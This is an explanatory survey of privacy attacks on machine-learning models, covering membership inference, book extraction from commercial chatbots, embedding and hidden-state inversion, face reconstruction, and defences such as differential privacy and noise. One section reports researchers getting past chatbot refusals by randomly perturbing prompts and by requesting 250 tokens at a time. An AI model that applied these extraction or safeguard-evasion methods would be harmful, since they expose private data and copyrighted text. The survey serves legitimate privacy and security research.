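
Membership inference is harder on language models, partly because developers often train them on each text only once. Some attacks that need less compute had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but their tests used texts from after the training cutoff as non-members, so an attack could do well by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by drawing members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models, which they call reference models. In normal training, with one pass through the data, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7.

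Repeated training on the same texts increased the leakage. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass through the whole dataset, but 0.74 after two passes through half of it. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes. Longer texts and texts used late in training were also easier to identify.

An attacker who could identify a text as a member could not necessarily recover it. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members, but extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. All these models were much smaller than current commercial ones. An outsider could not afford to train 128 versions of a leading model, so the study is better evidence of what a model can leak than of what an ordinary customer could learn.

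### Searching for a typical member of a class

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that a face-recognition model can reveal what a person looks like to someone who knows only the person's name. Their attack starts with a blank or approximate image $x$ and changes it to increase $f_c(x)$, the probability that the model gives to class $c$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla f_c(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient directly. Without them, the attacker can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the probability changes, which takes about 10,000 queries per step for a 10,000-pixel image. After enough steps, the image can become a blurred but recognisable face.

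The harm from finding a typical input for a class depends on what the class represents. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical input is a portrait of that person. A typical "car" may not resemble any particular training photograph, so finding one does not expose anyone. On larger networks, an unrestricted search often produces meaningless patterns to which the model gives a high probability. Later attacks therefore restrict the search to images from a generator. Some of the detail may then come from the generator's own training data, so a realistic result does not prove that the attack recovered a training image.

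Rounding the probabilities hides the effect of a small change to one pixel. As in weight recovery, an attacker can make larger changes or use a search that does not need gradients, but this takes more queries.

### Extracting books from chatbots

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the team verified the results by counting only passages of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words) that exactly matched a collection of text likely to resemble the training data. The longest such passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

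In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the beginning of a book, usually the first sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers resubmitted the instruction with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. They then repeatedly asked each model to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

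To exclude chance similarities, the count includes only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table shows results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
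| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. Although they chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily, most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The attack failed on a novel published after the models' training data ended, which supports the view that the recovered text came from memory. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure doesn't show that it had memorised little.

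### When does a match prove memorisation?

A model can produce a common phrase without having memorised it from a particular source, and it can repeat text from its prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article and checked whether it continued the article word for word. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of training texts. The false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

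The unseen articles date from after the training cutoff, so differences in subject matter could also affect this comparison. But the gap is wide at 50 tokens, and the only apparent false positive was text the model had seen.

Memorised text may be practically impossible to extract. If a model produces a passage with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author to set the threshold for memorisation. But an attacker with 100,000 queries could expect to extract only 12.3% of the text word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens per passage could differ. At a probability of $10^{-21}$, the highest threshold they used for any book, a 95% chance of success would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, or nearly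 seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

A dispute about fine-tuning centres on the length of a match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o reproduced long passages from copyrighted books after fine-tuning on other books, while the ordinary version followed the same plot in different words. It also reports that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper, who co-wrote both extraction studies described above, argues that this figure is invalid.

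The percentage includes any match of five or more words. For each excerpt, the researchers gave the model a detailed plot summary about half as long as the original and collected 100 answers. This produced roughly 100 times as much text as the book, so many matches could occur by chance. The researchers removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the summary, but Cooper objects that summaries can still leak the wording and that the study lacks a comparison with unseen books. Cooper accepts the passages of hundreds of words as genuine extraction. The evidence therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, but not that it recovers nearly a whole book.

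### Hiding scores, removing duplicates and filtering text

An attacker cannot calculate LiRA's score directly if a service returns only hard labels. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed how to infer membership without that score. The attacker submits many slightly altered copies of the record and counts how often the label changes. Training examples usually keep their label under larger changes because, as in dataset inference, they tend to lie further from the boundary between classes.

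Suppose a model still labels a photograph of a BMW "car" after 98 of 100 small alterations, while shadow models trained without the photograph do so after an average of 80. An attacker can then learn from the labels much of what the hidden probability would have revealed about whether the photograph was in the training data. Scrambling the probabilities without changing the top class fails for the same reason. Hiding or scrambling the probabilities makes the attacker send more queries, but the model still responds differently to its training examples than to other inputs.

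Removing duplicates from the training data addresses one cause of memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and notes that repeated sequences are more likely to be memorised. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that removing duplicates made models emit memorised text about ten times less often. Legitimate users lose little, since the model still trains on one copy of each sequence.

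One copy of a text can be enough for a model to memorise it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models disproportionately memorise rare or unusually formatted text, and that email addresses and phone numbers are particularly easy to extract. Exact duplicates are easier to find than the many slightly different quotations of a popular book.

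An output filter compares the model's answer with protected text and blocks matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example that an exact-match filter would miss. Under the sampling method tested, the model had no chance of producing one passage word for word, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five edits of it. A looser filter would catch more of these versions, but would also block more legitimate quotations.

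Ahmed and colleagues got past the safeguards of commercial services without rewriting the books. Claude stopped refusing when they requested 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000, and GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. A filter that blocks only text from the training data can also create a new leak, because an attacker can infer from a blocked answer that the text was in the training data.

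### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any single record, whatever attack they use. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. For every set $S$ of possible results,

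$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, usually much less than one divided by the number of records.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, including a record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. An attack that wrongly identifies 0.1% of non-members as members can therefore find at most about 0.27% of members, compared with the 10.3% that LiRA found in the unprotected CIFAR-10 model. If an attacker initially puts the chance that a record was in the training data at 50%, no result can raise that estimate above about 73%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000, and the guarantee does not rule out an attack that finds 99.9% of members at the same false-positive rate, though real attacks may find far fewer.

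The usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient for every example in a batch and shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can have a large influence. It then adds random noise before updating the weights. An accounting program adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

The noise and the shortened gradients make the model less accurate. Mokhtari and colleagues measured this on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The table gives the AUC for diagnosis, where a higher value means better diagnosis.

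| Training | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no public data | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Larger network, first trained on public images | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

For the larger network, strong protection lowers performance by 14 points, while $\varepsilon = 8$ lowers it by only three but guarantees little. Results on everyday pictures are much better. A network first trained on ImageNet reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but ImageNet contains similar pictures, and hospitals rarely have such a close public substitute for their own images. The guarantee also doesn't cover the public images.

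A weaker privacy guarantee can reduce the loss of accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$ without public images, and 88.2% at $\varepsilon = 4$. The method protects the pictures but treats the labels as public, so it would not suit a clinic whose diagnoses are secret. It adds noise to the model's output probabilities during training, but the gradients for earlier layers also depend directly on the picture, so the privacy proof needs careful checking. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that such proofs are notoriously easy to get wrong.

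*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of training a language model privately from the start. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model with $\varepsilon = 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training samples, it found no memorised continuations, even allowing for small differences from the original text. Earlier Gemma models without private training all showed some memorisation.

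VaultGemma scored 51.8% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3 of the same size. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differed in other ways. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also treats repeated sequences as separate records. A document could appear up to seven times in the training data, which would weaken $\varepsilon$ from 2 to as much as 14 for its contents, corresponding to a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. Similarly, in face recognition, protecting each photograph at $\varepsilon = 1$ gives someone with 20 photographs a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 20$. To protect people or whole documents, the owner has to treat all the records from each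 person or document as one unit, which usually requires more noise.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the weights, while a deployed language model exposes only its outputs. DP-SGD may therefore provide more protection than the service needs. That argument doesn't apply to open models such as VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download. It is also weaker for membership inference, because attackers who have the weights do only slightly better than those who see only the outputs, as Jebreel and Sánchez note.

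## What does a leaked embedding reveal about its source?

Differentially private training protects the records a model learned from, but not the texts and images that people later turn into embeddings. Anyone who obtains the embeddings of a document can recover much of its text, and sometimes all of it. Yet companies often treat embeddings as safe to share because people can't make sense of the numbers. A business may, for example, keep its documents private but send their embeddings to a hosting company.

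Vectors can leak from several places. The company that hosts a vector database already has the vectors stored in it. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) describes an insider who misconfigures a database and exposes its contents, and an attacker who intercepts the traffic between a database and an AI agent. Caches and logs may also hold copies, including the embeddings of users' questions. Hidden states can leak when a phone runs the first layers of a language model and sends the resulting vectors to a server that runs the rest.

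### How Vec2Text reconstructs a text

The best-known attack is Vec2Text, from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker must be able to submit texts to the embedding model that produced the stolen vector. They first collect many texts with their embeddings and train two networks, one to guess a text from its embedding and one to correct a guess. To invert a stolen embedding $e$, the attacker then follows these steps:

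1. The first network writes a guess.
2. The attacker submits the guess to the embedding model and receives its embedding $\hat e$.
3. The attacker calculates the cosine similarity between $\hat e$ and $e$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. The second network takes $e$, $\hat e$, the difference $e - \hat e$ and the guessed text, and writes a new guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the similarity reaches 1 or stops rising.

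A more thorough version keeps several guesses in each round, choosing those closest to the target. In Morris and colleagues' example, a one-sentence biography of the artist Nabo Gass, the first guess already had the name right, and later rounds corrected the details.

| Guess | Similarity | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist |
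| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

The second guess had a similarity of 0.99 even though it got the day and the town wrong, so a high similarity does not guarantee correct details. But different texts very rarely share an embedding, so an attacker who finds a reconstruction with a similarity of exactly 1 can be almost certain that it matches the original text.

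The attack depends on embedding each new guess. After 50 rounds, a correcting network that received these embeddings had recovered 52.0% of the texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for one that did not. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. After 20 rounds, exact recovery was 50.0% when the attack started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the first network's guess.

Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of texts exactly with the thorough version of the attack, but under favourable conditions. The texts were 32-token Wikipedia passages (about 24 words each), and the networks had trained on five million passages of the same kind and length. The embeddings came from GTR-base, an openly available model, and the attack ran for 50 rounds. With only one guess per round, it recovered 40.6%. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the thorough version recovered 60.9% of passages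 of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens, though it still got most of the words in the longer passages right.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with the networks that Morris and colleagues had released. It confirmed the main result, with 94% of texts recovered exactly, compared with the original 92%. On short passages embedded with OpenAI's model, the replication recovered only 4.8%, compared with the original 60.9%. The lower figure shows how sensitive the attack is to text length, but it does not refute the original result, because Morris and colleagues never released the network they had trained for that length. The replication had to use one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens.

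Seputis and colleagues also got weaker results on several kinds of text that the networks had not been trained on. For a set of biomedical texts, the score for overlapping phrases (BLEU, out of 100) was 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original experiments. Those experiments tested as few as 90 texts from some sets and may have used networks with more training, so the replication's lower figures are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar text.

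### Exact words, meaning and single facts

An attacker doesn't always need the exact text to learn something sensitive. Suppose the source is "Anna Weber tested positive for HIV in May". The reconstruction "Anna Weber's HIV test in May was positive" fails a test for exact recovery but reveals the same facts. "A woman tested positive for a virus" preserves some of the meaning but doesn't identify anyone. If the attacker already knows that the vector belongs to Anna Weber's file, recovering the single word "HIV" is enough to suggest her diagnosis.

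An attack can recover names from embeddings much more often than it recovers the exact text. Morris and colleagues ran Vec2Text on the embeddings of 32-token extracts from hospital notes, to which other researchers had added invented patient names. The attack recovered 26% of the extracts exactly and 89% of the full names. It was less reliable for specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

A recovered password is of little use unless it is exact. Seputis and colleagues embedded passwords from a real leak with OpenAI's model and recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. They recovered none from GTR-base embeddings. They embedded each password on its own, so these figures do not measure how often the attack would recover a password inside a longer document.

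### Commercial models in November 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text to attack two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and included GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

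| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were questions and requests that people might send to a chatbot, not patient records. Many such questions begin with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to reconstruct. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and did not measure how much of the text the networks could predict without the embedding. Such prediction could hardly produce a whole 70-character question, but it may explain part of the difference between categories.

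For ordinary prose, the average BERTScore was above 87 out of 100 with every model, which suggests that most reconstructions were close to the source in meaning. BERTScore does not measure whether names, numbers or diagnoses were correct, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure those separately. For code, both the BERTScore and the exact-match rate were lower, so the errors were not limited to occasional small ones such as a wrong bracket. However, the code snippets were short and few, so the result does not show that an access key in a company's source code would be safe.

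A determined attacker could probably do better than Elaasar and Lopes, who allowed five rounds of correction with one guess each, while the 92% result took 50 rounds with several guesses. Training the two networks for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. The attacker has to train them only once per embedding model and can then use them on any number of stolen vectors.

### What the attacker needs

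Vec2Text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings. This is a minor obstacle for a commercial model, since in 2023 Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million 70-token documents at 35 dollars. The pairs are harder to obtain if outsiders cannot query the model or do not know which one it is.

Later attacks need less data or less access to the model. ALGEN uses at most 1,000 pairs of texts and embeddings. ZSInvert, from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), and Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues, 2026) need no leaked texts, but they do need queries to the model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, which needs neither leaked texts nor queries.

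| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the stolen vectors | What the attack typically recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions of text–embedding pairs, and queries during the attack | Short texts, often exactly |
| ALGEN | Dozens to 1,000 text–embedding pairs | Part of the wording |
| ZSInvert | Queries to the embedding model | Approximate text |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of vectors from the same unknown model | Topics, some diagnoses, parts of the content |

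In ALGEN, the attacker first trains a generator to turn embeddings from their own model back into text, which requires only public sentences. The remaining task is to translate the victim's vectors into those of the attacker's model. For each leaked pair, the attacker embeds the text with their own model and then looks for the matrix $W$ that best converts one set of vectors into the other. If the rows of $E_V$ are the victim's vectors and the rows of $E_A$ are the attacker's, the least-squares solution is

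$$W = (E_V^\top E_V)^{-1} E_V^\top E_A.$$

Suppose each vector has two entries and the attacker has two leaked pairs. In the first, the victim's vector (1, 0) corresponds to the attacker's (0.6, 0.8), and in the second, (0, 1) corresponds to (−0.8, 0.6). A stolen vector (0.8, 0.6) then becomes 0.8 times (0.6, 0.8) plus 0.6 times (−0.8, 0.6), which is (0, 1). The attacker feeds this to the generator.

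Chen and colleagues measured the results with Rouge-L, a score out of 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on six embedding models, including about 41 on two from OpenAI. Vec2Text scored below 20 with the same number of pairs. The generator reached only 54 on embeddings from the attacker's own model, so a better generator would probably improve the attack.

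They also describe the attack as partially successful with a single pair, but the evidence for this is weak, since the score was about 10 and random vectors scored 7. With 30 pairs, the score rose above 20. If the attacker in the example had only the first pair, the usual substitute for the missing inverse would turn every stolen vector into a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), and the generator would receive almost no information about the individual text.

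ZSInvert and Zero2Text use queries instead of leaked pairs. In ZSInvert, a language model generates candidate texts. The attacker embeds them and builds on those closest to the stolen vector. A correction network then improves the result. The attacker can train this network in advance on a different embedding model, and it also works on models created after it was trained. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), Zero2Text uses a linear translation like ALGEN's but updates it during the attack. The pairs come from the attacker's own queries.

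In a vec2vec attack, the attacker knows only the general kind of text the stolen vectors represent, such as English. They train a network to translate the vectors into those of a familiar model, without having vectors from both models for the same text. The network is trained to produce translations that look like genuine vectors from the familiar model, return to the original when translated back, and keep similar texts close together. This is possible because embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns, even when their coordinates have nothing in common.

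The attack requires a large leak. For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues measured how often a translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. The rate was 92% after training on a million vectors from the unknown model, 81% after 50,000, and 1% after 10,000.

Jha and colleagues tried to infer diagnoses from the embeddings of hospital records by comparing the translated vectors with those of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two models had different underlying networks, at least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9 to 36% of records. When the models were closely related, the rate was 36 to 90%, but comparing the untranslated vectors worked better.

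They also used ZSInvert to reconstruct 50 company emails from their translated vectors. For some pairs of embedding models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails. The wording was loose; for example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval became a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. The translators had been trained on Wikipedia passages embedded with both models, whereas an attacker with only a stolen email database would have to train on the emails' vectors.

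### Identifying the embedding model

Vec2Text, ZSInvert and Zero2Text work only if the attacker queries the right embedding model, and the operators of many search systems do not disclose which one they use. An attacker can identify the model with the embedding inference attack, which Raelijohn and colleagues published in July 2026. This attack can be used to prepare for an inversion attack, but it does not reveal any private text by itself.

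The attacker needs a list of candidate models and a copy of the documents that the system searches. The researchers assume these documents are public. Users' questions may be more sensitive than the documents. For instance, a student asking for homework help might mention a relative's illness, and the embedding of that question could later leak.

The attacker sends a query and notes which documents come back, ignoring their order. They run the same search on their own computer with each candidate model and compare the two sets of documents with the Jaccard index:

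$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}$$

$S_v$ is the set of documents the victim's system returns, and $S_c$ is the set the candidate returns. If the victim's system returns documents A, B and C, a candidate that returns C, A and B has an index of 1 and stays on the list. A candidate that returns A, B and D has an index of 2/4, or 0.5, and the attacker rules it out.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 models. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions were enough to tell all the models apart, and when it returned five, 4,547 were. Strings of random letters, and instructions such as "Short answer only", worked every time. The method fails if the victim's model is not on the list, for example because its owner has privately modified it.

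A search system can make the attack harder by returning only documents whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the number of ordinary questions that worked for the attacker fell from 1,249 to 194, and none of the unusual queries worked. The effect on retrieval depends on the model. e5-large-v2 still found as many relevant documents as before, but the share that LaBSE found fell from 54% to 2%. Hiding the retrieved documents also keeps the evidence from the attacker, but users then cannot check the sources of an answer.

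### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

A language model computes a hidden state for every token, so a 20-token prompt produces 20 vectors at each layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) shows that an attacker with the model's weights and all the vectors from one layer can recover the prompt exactly. Its method, SIPIT, relies on each hidden state depending only on its own token and the tokens before it.

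The attacker runs the model on possible first tokens until one produces the first stolen vector. They keep that token, try possible second tokens after it, and continue to the end of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 attempts, although there are about $10^{45}$ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On Mistral-7B, it tested only about 60 tokens per position.

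SIPIT recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A tenth of the prompts were random sequences, so the method does not depend on guessing plausible sentences. It also recovered all the ten-token prompts tested on compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama.

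Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that, for almost all possible weights, two different prompts never produce the same final hidden state, so the last vector identifies the whole prompt in principle. But they did not give an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector, because an attacker who has only the last vector cannot check one token at a time. The theorem covers language models that read text from left to right, and does not automatically extend to differently designed embedding models such as GTR-base.

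A server that runs a model's later layers for a phone may well have everything SIPIT needs, because it receives the hidden states and often has access to the full model. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules for prompts should also apply to hidden states that a company stores or transmits.

### Rebuilding a face

Face-recognition systems usually store an embedding of each user's face. When someone tries to log in, the system embeds a new picture and accepts it if this embedding is close enough to the stored one. An attacker who steals the stored embedding does not need the original photograph, because any image with a similar embedding may pass.

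Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, trained an image generator on public photographs and their embeddings from the FaceNet model. They gave the generator the unprotected embeddings of 1,000 other people from each of three collections. FaceNet accepted 99.9% to 100% of the generated faces as the right person, whereas it accepted only about 1% of photographs of other people. Three earlier attacks reached 85.0%, 94.5% and 99.8% on one of the collections.

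On the same collection, FaceNet recognised real new photographs of the same person only 91.1% of the time. A generated face could do better because the attacker built it to match the stored vector, whereas a new photograph may differ in lighting, angle or expression. The test does not measure whether a friend would recognise the face or whether a different recognition system would accept it.

To pass the check on a real device, an attacker may also need to get a camera to accept the image. Prabhakar and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could unlock many commercially available smartphones. After such a leak, users cannot change their face the way they could change a password.

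## Does adding noise to embeddings protect them?

The owner of an embedding can add a small random number to every entry before storing or sending it. At the usual strength, this noise defeats the standard Vec2Text attack and barely affects search, but an attacker who expects the noise can remove enough of it to recover much of the text. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) still lists noise as a common defence against embedding inversion.

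### Why search survives and Vec2Text fails

If $e$ is the embedding, the owner releases

$$y = e + \lambda z,$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent random numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. Take an embedding with 768 entries and a length of 1, and let $\lambda$ be 0.01. The noise has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$. In so many dimensions it is almost at right angles to the embedding, so the cosine similarity between the released vector and the clean one is about $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.28^2} \approx 0.96$.

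A search system scores a document by multiplying its vector with the query's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Only the part of the noise that lies along the query changes this score, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.01. A document that scored 0.80 will almost always stay ahead of one that scored 0.70. Even among a million documents, the largest gain from noise is about 0.05. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the largest gain would be about 0.5, enough for an irrelevant document to outrank relevant ones.

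Vec2Text needs much finer information, because the difference that guides its corrections shrinks as the guess improves. For example, the second guess about the artist Nabo Gass had a similarity of 0.99 but the wrong birthday and town. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are 0.14 apart, so the noise is twice as long as the difference Vec2Text would use to correct these errors. If the service also adds fresh noise to the embedding of every guess, the combined noise has a length of about 0.39. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "double noise trap" in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*.

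The Vec2Text paper measured both effects on GTR-base embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens. The search score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results.

| $\lambda$ | Overlap with the original text (BLEU) | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Seputis and colleagues repeated the experiment on five of the search datasets, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each. They found the same pattern, with the best compromise again at $\lambda = 0.01$, but warned that a badly chosen $\lambda$ can easily harm search.

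They also tried rounding each entry to 8 bits, which needs no such tuning. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while the search score stayed at 0.281. On short questions from Quora, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The large drop on ArguAna is hard to explain, because if the largest entry of a vector is 0.2, 8-bit rounding changes each entry by at most 0.0008, and noise of about that size did little to stop Vec2Text in the original tests. Seputis and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train an attack to handle it.

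The property that keeps search working also helps an attacker who has a shortlist of possible texts. Suppose the attacker knows that a note reports either a positive or a negative test, and the embeddings of the two versions have a similarity of 0.99. The two embeddings are 0.14 apart, but noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ moves the stolen vector along the line between them by only about 0.01. An attacker who picks the version whose embedding is closer to the stolen vector will almost never be wrong.

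### An attack that removes the noise

Wang and colleagues designed their attack, DAEI, for someone who can submit texts to the embedding service but only ever sees noisy vectors. By submitting the same text ten times and measuring how much the returned vectors vary, the attacker can estimate $\lambda$ to within about 1%. Averaging those vectors would also cancel much of the noise, but only for the attacker's own texts, because the attacker has just one noisy copy of each stolen vector. An owner who repeatedly released the same document's embedding with fresh noise would lose this protection, since averaging 25 copies cuts the length of the noise from 0.28 to about 0.06.

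The attack trains a network $h$, the denoiser, to turn a noisy vector $y$ into an estimate of the clean one. Normally this requires clean examples, so that the attacker can measure the error $\lVert h(y) - e \rVert^2$. DAEI uses a formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate instead. For Gaussian noise, it has the same average as the true error but does not contain $e$:

$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\lambda^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i} - d\lambda^2$$

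Here $d$ is the number of entries. The first term measures how far the denoiser moves the vector, and the sum measures how closely its output follows small changes in the input, including noise. If a denoiser returns its input unchanged, the first term is zero and each of the 768 derivatives in the sum is 1. The formula then gives $2 \times 0.0768 - 0.0768 \approx 0.077$, which is the squared length of the noise and so the true error of doing nothing. The attacker can train the denoiser to lower this estimate without seeing a clean vector.

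The denoiser can improve on doing nothing because the embeddings of real texts do not fill the whole space. By one local measure, Wang and colleagues found that clean embeddings vary in about 48 directions instead of 768. Much of the noise points in other directions, and the denoiser learns to remove it. The full attack has four steps:

1. Train the denoiser on noisy vectors alone.
2. Train a network to write text from the denoised vectors.
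3. Train the two networks together, so that the denoiser keeps the details needed to write the text.
4. Train Vec2Text's correcting network, denoising both the target vector and the embedding of each guess.

Wang and colleagues trained the networks on up to seven million texts and tested them on reconstructions of up to 32 tokens. The table shows BLEU scores for two embedding models.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
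|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean vectors (no defence) | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Vec2Text on noisy vectors, trained on clean ones | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vec2Text on noisy vectors, trained on noisy ones | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| DAEI on noisy vectors | 48.8 | 31.5 |

DAEI reached 78% of the undefended score on GTR-base and 72% on GTE-base. Retraining Vec2Text on noisy vectors helped the attacker much less, so a defence that works against an attacker who retrains may still fail against one who removes the noise first.

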